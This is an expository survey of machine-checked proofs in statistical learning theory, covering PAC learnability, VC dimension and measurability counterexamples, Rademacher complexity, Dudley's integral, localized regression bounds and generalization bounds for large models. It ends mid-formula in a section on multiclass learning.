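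Formalizing the proof took moderate effort. Tristan reports in the chat thread that three people finished it in a summer, building on Mathlib's existing measure theory. However, their code quickly became outdated and works only with Lean 3.4.2, according to its repository, *stump-learnable*.

The result assumes that the input is a single number, that real arithmetic is exact, and that every label is correct. The last assumption matters most for this learner, because one wrong label can make its threshold far too high. In the example with uniform readings and t = 4, suppose that 1 percent of healthy patients are wrongly labeled "ill". A sample of 1,000 patients then contains about 6 such mistakes, and the largest of their readings will typically be around 9. The learner returns that reading as its threshold and wrongly calls about half the population ill. More data make this worse, because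 the highest mislabeled reading in a larger sample is probably higher. The agnostic version of PAC learning allows for wrong labels, but it would need another learner, such as one that picks the threshold with the fewest training mistakes. Tassarotti and colleagues leave the agnostic version to future work.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee may be weaker than a doctor would expect. If 4 percent of the population are ill, a rule that classifies everyone as healthy has an error of 4 percent, which is within the theorem's error bound for ε = 0.05. To guarantee that the test misses at most 5 percent of the ill patients, the scientist would have to set ε to 0.05 · 0.04 = 0.002. With δ = 0.01, she would need 2,301 patients instead of 90.

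## VC dimension and the measurability problem

The proof for decision stumps relies on the order of the real numbers, so it does not carry over to other classes. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that any class of rules with two labels is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, provided the class meets a measurability condition. Blumer and colleagues proved it in 1989, building on work that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971. *Machine Learning Theory 2026* (van Erven, 2026) gives a version with six equivalent conditions. One is that every learner that minimizes the training error is a PAC learner, and this can fail if the class violates the measurability condition.

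### Counting labelings

A class with infinitely many rules still produces only finitely many labelings of m given points, at most 2ᵐ. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a much lower limit. If the class has VC dimension d, the number of labelings is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m points. For dimension 3 and 10 points, this is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, compared with 1,024 possible labelings. For 100 points it is 166,751, compared with about 1.3 · 10³⁰. When m is at least d, the sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ, so it grows like a power of m and not exponentially.

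Keskin (2026) proves the lemma formally in *Sauer-Shelah Lemma*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs. The proof uses a stronger statement, that a family of sets shatters at least as many sets as it has members. This applies to labelings because each labeling corresponds to the set of points that get label 1. For example, threshold rules on three points a < b < c produce four such sets, the empty set, {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. They also shatter four sets, the empty set and the three single points. A family of dimension d shatters only sets of at most d points. The sum above is the number of those sets, so the family has at most that many members.

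Keskin proves the stronger statement by induction. He picks a point x that some members of the family contain and others do not, which splits the family into two smaller ones. By the induction hypothesis, each of these shatters at least as many sets as it has members. If only one of them shatters a set S, the whole family shatters S. If both do, the whole family shatters S and also S with x added. The whole family therefore shatters at least as many sets as it has members.

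The Isabelle proof assumes finitely many points, which is enough because learning theory applies the lemma to one finite sample at a time. However, Keskin defines the VC dimension as a natural number, which cannot be infinite, so the fundamental theorem needs a different definition. Mathlib also contains the lemma, stated for families of finite sets.

### A second sample that exists only in the proof

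MLCert's union bound needs a finite class. An infinite class produces only finitely many labelings of the training sample, but the bound can't be summed over those labelings instead, because each would need a rule to represent it, and the choice of that rule would depend on the sample. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* (Gupta, 2026), the companion text to a Lean library, makes this mistake in one paragraph, although its main argument avoids it.

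Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved the problem with a second sample, often called the ghost sample. For a learner that makes no training mistakes, the argument has four steps.

1. Call a training sample S of m examples bad if some rule in the class fits it perfectly but has a true error above ε. Draw a ghost sample T of the same size. If m is at least 8/ε, such a rule has an error of at least ε/2 on T with probability at least ½. The probability of a bad S is therefore at most twice the probability of the event E that some rule makes no mistakes on S and has an error of at least ε/2 on T.
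2. Pair up the examples in S and T, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether its two examples trade places. All the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the swaps do not change the probability of E.
3. Hold the 2m examples fixed, so that only the coins are random. Rules that label these examples identically now behave identically, and one of them can represent the rest before any coin is tossed. Take a labeling with at least εm/2 mistakes. For E to happen, every mistake must end up in T, which has probability at most 2^(−εm/2).
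4. Write Π(2m) for the largest number of labelings that the class produces on 2m points. By the union bound, the probability of a bad sample is at most 2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2).

The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds Π(2m) by a polynomial in m, while the last factor shrinks exponentially. For VC dimension 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below δ at 680 examples.

The converse extends the earlier argument about labelings of the whole numbers to every class of infinite dimension. If a learner asks for m examples, we can choose 2m points that the class shatters, give each the same probability, and label them by tossing coins. The sample reveals the labels of at most half of the points, and the learner can only guess the rest, so its expected error is at least ½ · ½ = ¼. Some labeling therefore gives an average error of at least ¼, and for that labeling the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at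 least 1/7. So no learner can succeed for ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1, whatever m is. This direction needs no extra condition on the class, because it uses only finitely many points.

### An event that may have no probability

The ghost-sample argument requires the event E to have a probability. For a single measurable rule, the pairs of samples (S, T) for which the rule fits S and fails on T form a measurable set. E is the union of these sets over all rules in the class. A countable union of measurable sets is measurable, but an uncountable one need not be. For example, any set of real numbers, even a non-measurable one, is a union of single points, each of which is a Borel set.

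This matters in steps 2 and 3, which average over the coins first and then over the samples. Fubini's theorem permits this order, but it requires E to be measurable. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, remarks that authors typically don't mention the condition, because arguably every class that comes up in theory or practice satisfies it.

For classes that don't satisfy it, the conclusion itself can be false. Blumer and colleagues gave an example in 1989, adapting one by Durst and Dudley. It assumes the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. Under this hypothesis, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. The class contains the rule that labels everything 1 and, for each number y, the rule that labels the predecessors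 of y 1 and everything else 0. Of any two rules, one gives label 1 wherever the other does, so the VC dimension is 1.

The learner returns the smallest set of predecessors that contains all the examples with label 1, and this set always fits the sample perfectly. If the examples are uniformly distributed and the true rule labels everything 1, the learner returns a countable set, which has probability 0, so its true error is 100 percent however many examples it gets.

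### The same failure without the continuum hypothesis

The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. The 1989 example therefore meant that nobody could prove from ZFC that finite VC dimension makes every consistent learner (one that always fits its examples) PAC. It left open whether ZFC refutes this claim. In August 2026, *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) showed that ZFC does refute it.

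Campos and colleagues replace countable sets with Borel sets of length 0. The union of countably many sets of length 0 always has length 0, but the union of a larger collection may not. They take the smallest number of length-0 sets whose union can fail to have length 0, and build a sequence of that many Borel sets of length 0, each containing all the earlier ones. This is possible because at every step there are fewer earlier sets than that smallest number, so their union still has length 0. The union Y of the whole sequence does not have length 0. By restricting and rescaling the uniform distribution, they obtain a distribution under which each set in the sequence has probability 0 but every Borel set containing Y has probability 1, which means that Y has outer probability 1.

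The class consists of the empty set, the sets in the sequence and the whole interval, and its VC dimension is again 1. The learner works as follows:

- If no example has label 1, it returns the empty set.
- If the examples with label 1 all lie in Y, it returns the first set in the sequence that contains them.
- Otherwise, it returns the whole interval.

This learner fits every sample. But if the true rule is the whole interval and all the examples lie in Y, it returns a set of probability 0, so its error is 100 percent. For every sample size, the set of samples that lie entirely in Y has outer probability 1.

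The claim about consistent learners is therefore false for general classes of Borel sets, and a formal theorem that omits the measurability condition would be wrong. The example does not show that the class is unlearnable, because a learner that returns the whole interval whenever all labels are 1 would get this true rule right immediately. Pestov proved under Martin's Axiom, which is weaker than the continuum hypothesis, that every class of finite VC dimension whose rules are measurable for every distribution has a PAC learner. Campos and colleagues do not establish whether their class has a PAC learner in ZFC alone.

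### Conditions that give the event a probability

In *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (2024), Lothar Sebastian Krapp and Laura Wirth made the hidden assumptions of the standard proof explicit. Gupta (2026) compares their condition with a weaker one in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*. Both conditions concern the gap between a rule's error on the ghost sample T and its error on the training sample S. Krapp and Wirth require the largest such gap over all rules in the class to be a Borel measurable function of S and T. They also require the largest gap between true error and training error to be Borel measurable.

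Gupta considers a slightly larger version of E, the event that some rule has a gap of at least ε/2. Under Krapp and Wirth's condition, this event is a Borel set. Gupta points out that the proof only needs the event to be null-measurable, meaning that it differs from a measurable set by a set of probability 0. This is enough to give the event a well-defined probability.

He proves this for every class whose rules depend on a parameter θ, such as a list of real numbers, if the label is a measurable function of θ and the input x together. The true labeling must also be measurable, which is automatic if it belongs to a class of measurable rules. The argument goes from a Borel set to an analytic set to a null-measurable set:

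- The triples (θ, S, T) for which the rule θ has a gap of at least ε/2 form a Borel set, because the gap is a finite sum of measurable functions.
- A pair (S, T) belongs to the event if some θ completes such a triple. The event is therefore the shadow that the Borel set casts when θ is dropped. Mathematicians call such a shadow analytic, and it need not be a Borel set.
- Every analytic set is null-measurable for every probability distribution, by a theorem of Gustave Choquet.

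An example separates the two conditions. Let A be an analytic set of real numbers that is not Borel. The class contains the rule that labels everything 0 and, for each a in A, the rule that labels a as 1 and everything else 0. Take one training example x, one ghost example y and a true labeling of 0 everywhere. The rule for a is right on x and wrong on y exactly when y = a and x ≠ a. For ε = 1, the event is therefore the set of pairs (x, y) with y in A and x ≠ y. If this set were Borel, fixing x at a number outside A would leave a Borel set of values for y. Those values are exactly A, so the event is not Borel. Krapp and Wirth's condition therefore fails for this class, while Gupta's holds.

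The class is easy to learn. A learner can return the rule for a point a if it sees a with label 1, and otherwise label everything 0. Its error exceeds ε only if a has probability above ε and never appears among the m examples, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The example shows that Krapp and Wirth assumed more than necessary, but learning this class doesn't require the weaker condition. Gupta acknowledges that the facts about analytic sets are classical and that Pollard and Dudley had used similar conditions. His contributions are to identify exactly where the proof needs measurability, construct the separating example and give the Lean proofs.

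### What the Lean library proves

Those proofs belong to the Formal Learning Theory Kernel, a Lean 4 library unrelated to the kernel that checks Lean proofs. Its website lists 354 theorems with no sorry and describes the work as a "human-guided, AI-driven proof search". The only earlier attempt it names at PAC theory with VC dimension is Google's formal-ml, an incomplete Lean 3 project with one sorry. FormalSLT, the library with confidence sequences, also covers VC theory. According to *From Agents to Axioms*, machine-written changes enter FormalSLT only after Lean builds the library and an automatic check lists the axioms.

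The main theorem of Gupta's library, as FLT_Proofs' *PAC Learning Theorems* prints it, has five parts. The central one is that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the library proves both directions. Three further parts give conditions equivalent to finite dimension:

- The number of labelings obeys the Sauer–Shelah bound for some d.
- Rademacher complexity tends to 0 at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution.
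- The class has a finite compression scheme, which reduces any sample to a limited number of examples, plus some side information, from which all its labels can be recovered.

The remaining part is about sample sizes. For a learnable class of dimension d ≥ 1, with ε at most ¼ and δ at most 1/7, a learner needs at least (d − 1)/2 examples, regardless of ε. For d = 101, this minimum is 50 examples whether the permitted error is 25 percent or 0.1 percent. The theorem gives no explicit upper bound, only the existence of a sufficient sample size that depends on ε and δ, so a specific figure such as 680 examples does not follow from it. Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *The VC Characterization* links the same Lean theorem to a prose statement with an upper bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which the Lean version lacks. The Lean theorem also doesn't cover agnostic learning.

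Its measurability condition is a bigger restriction. FLT_Proofs' *Measurability Infrastructure for Learning Theory* defines it in three parts. Every rule in the class must be measurable, the event from the ghost-sample argument must be null-measurable, and every function from the inputs to {0, 1} must be measurable, even if it is not in the class. The last requirement fails for the real numbers with their Borel sets, because any non-Borel set defines a function that is not measurable. The library's fundamental theorem therefore does not apply to the blood test with real-valued readings, a case Tassarotti and colleagues had already covered. Lean does not check comments, and one in the same file wrongly lists ℝⁿ with its Borel sets as an example that meets the requirement.

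The condition holds on a countable set of inputs if all its subsets are measurable, and this includes all the inputs a computer can store. But if the set is finite, the VC dimension cannot exceed its size, so every class is PAC learnable and the equivalence is of little use without explicit sample sizes. The theorem is more informative for countably infinite sets, such as the whole numbers or texts of any length.

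Gupta's weaker condition would avoid the restriction, and he has proved in Lean that classes with a suitable parameter θ satisfy it. But none of the Lean theorems he lists derives PAC learnability from that condition, so this step seems to have been done only on paper.

The definition of PAC learnability has a subtler weakness, which involves non-measurable sets. Mathlib assigns these sets their outer probability. Gupta's library requires the good samples to have probability at least 1 − δ, while Campos and colleagues require the bad samples to have outer probability at most δ. These requirements can differ because a set and its complement can both have outer probability 1. They agree when the set of inputs is countable and all its subsets are measurable.

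Comments in the library record earlier theorem statements that Gupta had to repair. One said only that some number is at most the required sample size, which is trivially true of 0. Another allowed a "distribution" with total probability 0, which made the theorem vacuous. A third was false. The lemma `sauer_shelah` still states only that the number of labelings has some bound, which the documentation calls trivially true. The library proves the real bound under another name, but Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *Stage 1* links the full Sauer–Shelah lemma to `sauer_shelah`.

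Gupta reports that he verified the library with Comparator, a Lean community tool for checking proofs. No independent review of the library seems to have appeared. Such a review matters because the problems above lie in definitions, theorem statements and descriptions, where a proof checker cannot detect them.

### Networks with real weights

For a network of fixed shape, θ is a finite list of real weights. The network computes its output from sums, products and activation functions such as ReLU, which are all measurable, so the label is a measurable function of the weights and input together. Gupta's argument then shows that the event has a probability. If the weights are stored in a fixed number of bits, the class is finite and the event is a finite union of measurable sets, so the problem does not arise. The learners in the counterexamples depend on orderings and sequences that nobody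 can write as a program. For actual networks, measurability still has to be proved, but the proof is routine and the issue is no reason to doubt the theorem.

However, a finite number of weights does not guarantee a finite VC dimension. The family of rules "1 if sin(θx) > 0, otherwise 0" has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. ReLU networks of a fixed shape have a finite VC dimension, but the bound may still require more data than is available. MLCert's networks each have 7,940 weights, and its training set had 240,000 examples. If the VC dimension were also 7,940, the ghost-sample bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would require about 1.6 million examples. The requirement is so large partly because a VC bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on the actual distribution and can be much smaller.

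## Rademacher complexity and Dudley's integral in Lean

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random signs on the examples at hand. A bound based on it can shrink when the data are easier than the worst case that a VC bound has to cover, as real data may be, for instance if many examples are nearly identical. Rademacher complexity also applies to real-valued predictors and accounts for the size of their outputs. Two groups have developed this theory in Lean 4. One proved bounds that hold for every predictor in a class, and the other proved sharper bounds for least-squares regression.

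### Fitting random signs

Take examples x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, which are 1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on this sample is the average, over all patterns of signs, of

max over f in F of |σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)| / n

The expected Rademacher complexity R(F) is the average of the empirical one over samples from the distribution μ. Some textbooks leave out the absolute value.

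For example, if two patients have different blood test readings, the threshold rules can label them (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1), with the lower reading listed first. If the readings are equal, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are possible.

| Signs | Maximum, different readings | Maximum, equal readings |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | ½ | 0 |
| −, + | ½ | 0 |
| −, − | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ¾ | ½ |

The empirical complexity is therefore ¾ or ½, depending on the sample. If each reading is independently 0 or 1 with probability ½, two readings are equal half the time, so the expected complexity is 5/8. The VC dimension is 1 whatever the readings are.

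### From signs to a generalization bound

Sho Sonoda, Kazumi Kasaura, Yuma Mizuno, Kei Tsukamoto and Naoto Onda formalized the standard bound in a library described in auto-res' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*. Suppose all functions in F have values between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, every f in F then satisfies

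|average of f on the sample − expected value of f| ≤ 2R(F) + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

If f is the loss of a predictor, the left side is the gap between its training loss and its expected loss on new data. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof into concentration, symmetrization and a reduction to Rademacher complexity, and the Lean proof has much the same structure.

Symmetrization bounds the average size of the largest gap. It replaces the expected value of f with the average on a ghost sample x₁′, …, xₙ′, as in the VC proof. Swapping xᵢ and xᵢ′ reverses the sign of f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) without changing the distribution, so we can multiply each difference by a random sign. The sum then splits into one part for each of the two samples, and each part contributes R(F), which gives the factor 2.

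Concentration shows that the largest gap is rarely far above its average. The tool is McDiarmid's inequality. If a quantity g depends on n independent inputs, and replacing input i changes g by at most cᵢ, then

Pr[g − average of g ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2ε²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²))

Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n, so the right side becomes exp(−nε²/(2b²)). Setting this equal to δ gives the last term of the bound.

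Textbooks prove McDiarmid's inequality by revealing the inputs one at a time and following the conditional expectation of g. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, which makes it hard to calculate with, so Sonoda's group wrote the conditional expectations as ordinary integrals over the inputs not yet revealed. The two are equal because the inputs are independent. Every rearrangement under an integral sign also needed a new proof that the integrals exist, and these proofs take up a large share of many lemmas.

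R(F) depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can calculate it exactly from a sample. The library also has a version that uses the empirical complexity of the observed sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* explains that this version is slightly looser because it must allow for variation between samples.

### Linear predictors on 10,000 examples

A linear predictor computes w · x. Suppose the weights w have length at most W and the inputs have length at most X. The Lean theorem bounds the empirical complexity by

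XW/√n

For given signs, the maximizing w points in the direction of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, so the maximum is W/n times the length of this sum. The squared length averages ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖², because the products of different terms average to zero. This is at most nX², so the average length is at most X√n.

With X = W = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01. The outputs lie between −1 and 1, so b = 1, and for δ = 0.05 the last term of the general bound is 0.0245. The gap is therefore at most 0.0445 for all such predictors at once. This bound does not depend on the number of entries in x. For inputs with a million entries, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about a million, so 10,000 examples would be far too few for a VC bound.

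The gap in this example is between average outputs, so bounding a classifier's error takes one more step. If the labels y are 1 or −1, the theorem can be applied to yx in place of x. It then bounds the gap between the average training margin and the expected margin, where the margin y(w · x) is positive when the sign of w · x matches the label. No margin exceeds 1 here, so 1 − margin is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every wrong answer. Its expected value is therefore an upper limit on the error rate. If the average training margin is 0.8, the true error is at most 0.2 + 0.0445, or about 24 percent.

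This shortcut fails when margins can exceed 1. The usual remedy is a contraction inequality, which limits how much a loss function with bounded slope can increase the complexity. According to auto-res, the library has this inequality only for finite classes, and an extension is planned.

A second theorem covers weights whose absolute values add up to at most W, with every input entry between −X and X. For d entries, the bound is

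XW√(2 ln(2d))/√n

With X = W = 1 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.039 for a thousand entries and 0.054 for a million.

### Uncountable classes

The largest gap over an uncountable class may not be measurable, a problem that also arises in the VC theorem. Sonoda's group first proved the bound for countable classes, then extended it to classes where the output is a continuous function of the weights and some countable set of weights comes arbitrarily close to all the others. By continuity, the largest gap over this countable set equals that over the whole class. For linear predictors, the countable set can be the weights with rational entries.

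The argument also requires the expected value of the output to be continuous in the weights. To prove this, the group had to assume that the space of weights is first countable, which roughly means that sequences are enough to describe closeness. They note that standard textbooks do not emphasize this condition. It holds when the weights are lists of real numbers, so it causes no difficulty in practice.

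The extension covers the output of a ReLU network because that output is continuous in the network's weights. It does not cover the predicted label, which jumps when the output crosses the decision threshold, so a bound on the error rate needs either a continuous loss, such as 1 − margin above, or a different measurability argument, such as Gupta's.

### Dudley's entropy integral

Most classes have no formula as simple as XW/√n. Dudley's entropy integral bounds their complexity by counting how many functions it takes to approximate the rest. The distance between two functions is the root-mean-square difference of their outputs on the sample. The covering number N(u) is the smallest number of functions in the class such that every function in the class is within distance u of one of them. The theorem in Lean, for the complexity without absolute values, is

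complexity ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du

where the integral runs from ε to c/2. The number c is an upper limit on the root-mean-square output of any function in the class, and ε can be any positive number below c/2.

The proof uses chaining, a method that approximates each function in stages. It starts with a coarse set of functions and moves to finer sets, halving the approximation distance each time. As the sets get finer, they contain more functions, but the steps between successive approximations get smaller. Adding up the contributions of all stages gives the integral.

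The functions θx, with θ between 0 and 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, can be covered by functions whose values of θ are 2u apart, so N(u) is at most 1/(2u), rounded up. With c = 1, 10,000 examples and a tiny ε, Dudley's bound is about 0.064, while the theorem for linear predictors gives 0.01 for the same class. Dudley's theorem is therefore mainly useful where no direct calculation is available. Formalizing it took Sonoda's group about half a year of additional work.

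### The case against bounding a whole class

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, criticize this approach because it controls the gap over the entire class, which they say leads to loose rates and limited applications. A simple measurement problem shows what they mean. Someone wants to estimate an unknown number θ* between −1 and 1 from 10,000 measurements, each with independent noise from the standard normal distribution. Least squares chooses the θ between −1 and 1 with the smallest sum of squared errors. Since θ fits the data at least as well as θ*, a short calculation gives

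(θ − θ*)² ≤ 2(θ − θ*) · m

where m is the average noise. With probability 95 percent, m is between −0.0196 and 0.0196.

A class-wide argument uses only the fact that θ and θ* are at most 2 apart, so the squared error is at most 4 · 0.0196, or about 0.078. But the right side shrinks as θ gets closer to θ*. Dividing both sides by the distance between θ and θ* bounds this distance by 2 · 0.0196, so the squared error is at most about 0.0015. With a hundred times as many measurements, the class-wide bound falls by a factor of 10 and the second bound by a factor of 100.

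Localization applies this reasoning to general classes. It measures how well the functions within some distance r of the true function f* can fit random noise, rather than all functions in the class. Zhang and colleagues look for an r at which this measure, divided by r, is at most r/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Their main theorem then bounds the squared error of least squares. In the measurement problem, its explicit constants give a bound of 0.0096 at 95 percent confidence, which is looser than the direct calculation but also falls in proportion to 1/n.

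Sonoda's group does not seem to have published a reply. Their library now includes bounds on excess risk, the difference between a predictor's expected loss and the lowest in its class, but its documentation lists no localized bounds.

The criticism is fair for least squares, but the class-wide theorem holds for whatever predictor training returns. The localized theorem requires an exact least-squares solution and normally distributed noise, and it bounds error only at the training inputs, comparing the fitted values with the noiseless ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a textbook result that transfers such bounds to new inputs, but their list of main formal results does not include it.

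### Concentration for normal noise

McDiarmid's inequality does not apply to normal noise, because replacing one noise value can change the result by any amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. If g never changes by more than L times the distance between its inputs, and Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, then

Pr[|g(Z) − average of g(Z)| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²))

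The bound does not depend on how many numbers are in the list. For example, the Euclidean length of the vector Z has L = 1. With 10,000 numbers, this length averages about 100, and it differs from its average by 3 or more with probability at most 2.2 percent.

The proof begins with an inequality about coin tosses. Sums of many coin tosses approach a normal distribution, which gives the corresponding inequality for one normal variable. Another theorem extends it to many variables, and an approximation argument, which textbooks often skip, extends it to functions that are not smooth.

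Zhang and colleagues also proved Dudley's theorem for sub-Gaussian processes. Such a process assigns a random variable to each point of a space, and the difference between any two of these variables varies no more widely than a normal variable whose standard deviation is proportional to the distance between the points. Random signs and normal noise both produce sub-Gaussian processes, so this theorem is more general than the one about Rademacher complexity.

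### Two regression rates

For linear regression, the localized theory gives a squared error of order σ²r/n, where r is now the rank of the input matrix, the number of independent directions in the data. Under a class-wide bound, the error would fall only in proportion to 1/√n.

The other application is regression in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most R. This constraint favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero, and allows more weights than examples. With d weights and n examples, the error is of order R√(ln d/n). The main difficulty was to find a bound on the covering number that does not grow exponentially with d. Zhang and colleagues formalized a method by Bernard Maurey, which treats each predictor as the average of a random choice among 2d + 1 simple ones. An average of k such choices is typically within R/√k of the target, so the possible averages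 of k choices cover the class. For R = 1, distance 0.1 and a million weights, the logarithm of the covering number is then at most about 1,450, compared with about 3 million from the volume argument they used for ordinary linear regression.

Localization does not seem to improve the rate for this class, because a class-wide argument also gives an error of order √(ln d/n). Linear regression is therefore the better evidence for their criticism.

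### What the textbooks left unstated

The formal versions of these theorems have several assumptions that Zhang and colleagues say textbooks typically omit:

- The largest fit to noise has a finite average, at each of the two distances that the proof uses.
- The same holds separately for the largest positive and the largest negative fit.
- Some function in the class lies at exactly the distance that the proof considers.

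Lean needs such conditions partly because it gives undefined expressions a default value. In Mathlib, the integral of a non-integrable function is 0. Without the first condition, a class could therefore count as having zero complexity, and the theorem would imply an almost perfect fit.

On paper, these assumptions do not restrict the theorem. With fixed inputs and normal noise, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the largest fit by a multiple of the noise vector's length, which has a finite average. The theorem assumes that the class contains every function on the line between f* and any of its members, so if no function lies at the required distance, none lies further away and the error is small anyway. The omissions are therefore missing steps rather than errors, but a user of the Lean theorem still has to prove each condition.

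### People, AI agents and priority

Zhang and colleagues produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Opus 4.5. People planned the proofs and split them into small lemmas, and the agent wrote most of the Lean code. The paper sorts the library's definitions and theorems by how much help the agent needed.

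| Division of labor | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent proved the result alone | about 15% |
| People gave a sketch and the agent filled in the details | about 30% |
| People wrote a full proof in ordinary language and the agent formalized it | about 40% |
| People had to intervene in the work itself | about 15% |

Loose instructions failed on the first attempt about 70 percent of the time. The failure rate fell to about 15 percent when each task came with an exact Lean statement, a list of useful lemmas, a detailed plan and a set of limits. One theorem still took four versions of the instructions. The first version called for Fatou's lemma, which requires nonnegative functions, but t · ln t is negative between 0 and 1. Since t · ln t never falls below −1/e, a later version solved the problem by shifting the function upwards.

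Sonoda's group, by contrast, worked mostly by hand for over two years. From mid-2025 they used AI for routine rewriting, but found it could not reliably write complete proofs.

Zhang and colleagues consider misstated theorems the most dangerous failure. They found three false statements that had survived several rounds of the agent's own checks. The agent could not prove them and kept reporting a `sorry`, but only a person recognized that the statements were wrong.

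The printed Lean theorem for linear regression is true but weaker than intended. It says that there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that the squared error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r). But the statement introduces these constants after n, σ and the inputs, so they may depend on all of them. For any fixed regression problem, a large enough C₁ makes the claim true for almost any method, so the theorem does not establish a rate. The definition of PAC learnability raises the same issue of quantifier order. The proof probably gives constants that work for every n, since the main error theorem has explicit ones, and moving them to the front of the statement would fix the problem.

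Zhang and colleagues claim the first formalization of Dudley's theorem for sub-Gaussian processes. That claim is compatible with the earlier library's theorem, which covers only Rademacher complexity. Sonoda's group calls the two Dudley proofs independent, but also says the later project started from existing code, including the group's own. The appendix by Zhang and colleagues supports the point about existing code, because its instructions are to put new files in a folder called FoML, the name of the earlier library. "From scratch" in their subtitle therefore seems to describe the new theorems better than the whole code base. Emin Karayel and Yong Kiam Tan formalized McDiarmid's inequality before either group, adding it to Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs in 2023.

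### Vacuous bounds for deep networks

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees only what is already known, such as that an error rate is at most 100 percent. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit random labels on their training images. A class that fits every pattern of signs has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so a bound that holds for the whole class is vacuous. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave examples where such a bound is still nearly vacuous even if the class contains only networks that gradient descent is likely to return, although those networks have a small test error.

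Limiting the size of the weights helps less for networks than for linear predictors, because many norm-based bounds multiply the norms of all the layers. If each of ten layers has norm 3, the product is 59,049, and the 0.01 from the linear example becomes about 590. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds on a network's weights are vacuous too, and studies the choice of a prompt for a language model instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are so many possible 20-token prompts that MLCert's finite-class bound on the gap would still be above 1 with 100 examples. If a prior fixed in advance gave the chosen prompt a probability of e⁻²⁰, the bound would be about 0.34.

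Some recent bounds for large models are non-vacuous but loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting active features in a dictionary of about 16,000 or 25,000, rather than weights. The loss is in bits per token, and the baseline is guessing uniformly among all tokens.

| Model | Examples for calibration | Measured loss | Bound | Baseline |
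|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, compared with about 165 for the measured loss. The guarantee for GPT-2 Small is only slightly better than random guessing. Khoat Than and Dat Phan proposed other bounds in 2025 that apply to trained networks without modifying them. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses certifiable surrogates, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses a method of training language models on tasks whose answers a program can check.

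None of these bounds for large models seems to have a formal proof. FormalSLT has general PAC-Bayes theorems, and Gupta's library covers compression of samples, but neither appears to contain a PAC-Bayes or compression bound for a particular deep network. Norm-based bounds for networks also seem missing. Dudley's theorem could give such a bound, but the proof would require covering numbers for networks with bounded weights, which auto-res still lists as future work.

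## Learning-theory papers published with their own Lean proofs

Most of the theorems in the preceding sections were known on paper before anyone formalized them. In 2026, several papers published new theorems together with Lean proofs, as Bortolotto and colleagues did for their depth theorem. Two of these papers, one on learning with many labels and one on training without labels, report developments with no `sorry`, but both still rely on unproved mathematics, which they handle differently.

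### An error rate for more than two labels

VC dimension is for rules with two labels. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, study rules with any finite number of labels, which need two measures of size:

- The Natarajan dimension d_N is the largest number of points at which someone can pick two labels each so that the class produces every combination of them. If there are only two labels, this is the VC dimension.
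- The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension d_DS is the largest number of points on which the class produces a finite set of labelings with the following property: for each labeling and each point, another labeling in the set differs from it only at that point.

The six labelings (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1) of two points have DS dimension 2. From (1,1), for example, changing only the second label gives (1,2), and changing only the first gives (3,1). But if we choose any two labels for each point, at least one of the four combinations is missing from the six, so the Natarajan dimension is 1.

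Write L* for the lowest error in the class. The main theorem is that a learner can always bring its error to within about

√(L*·d_N/n) + d_DS/n

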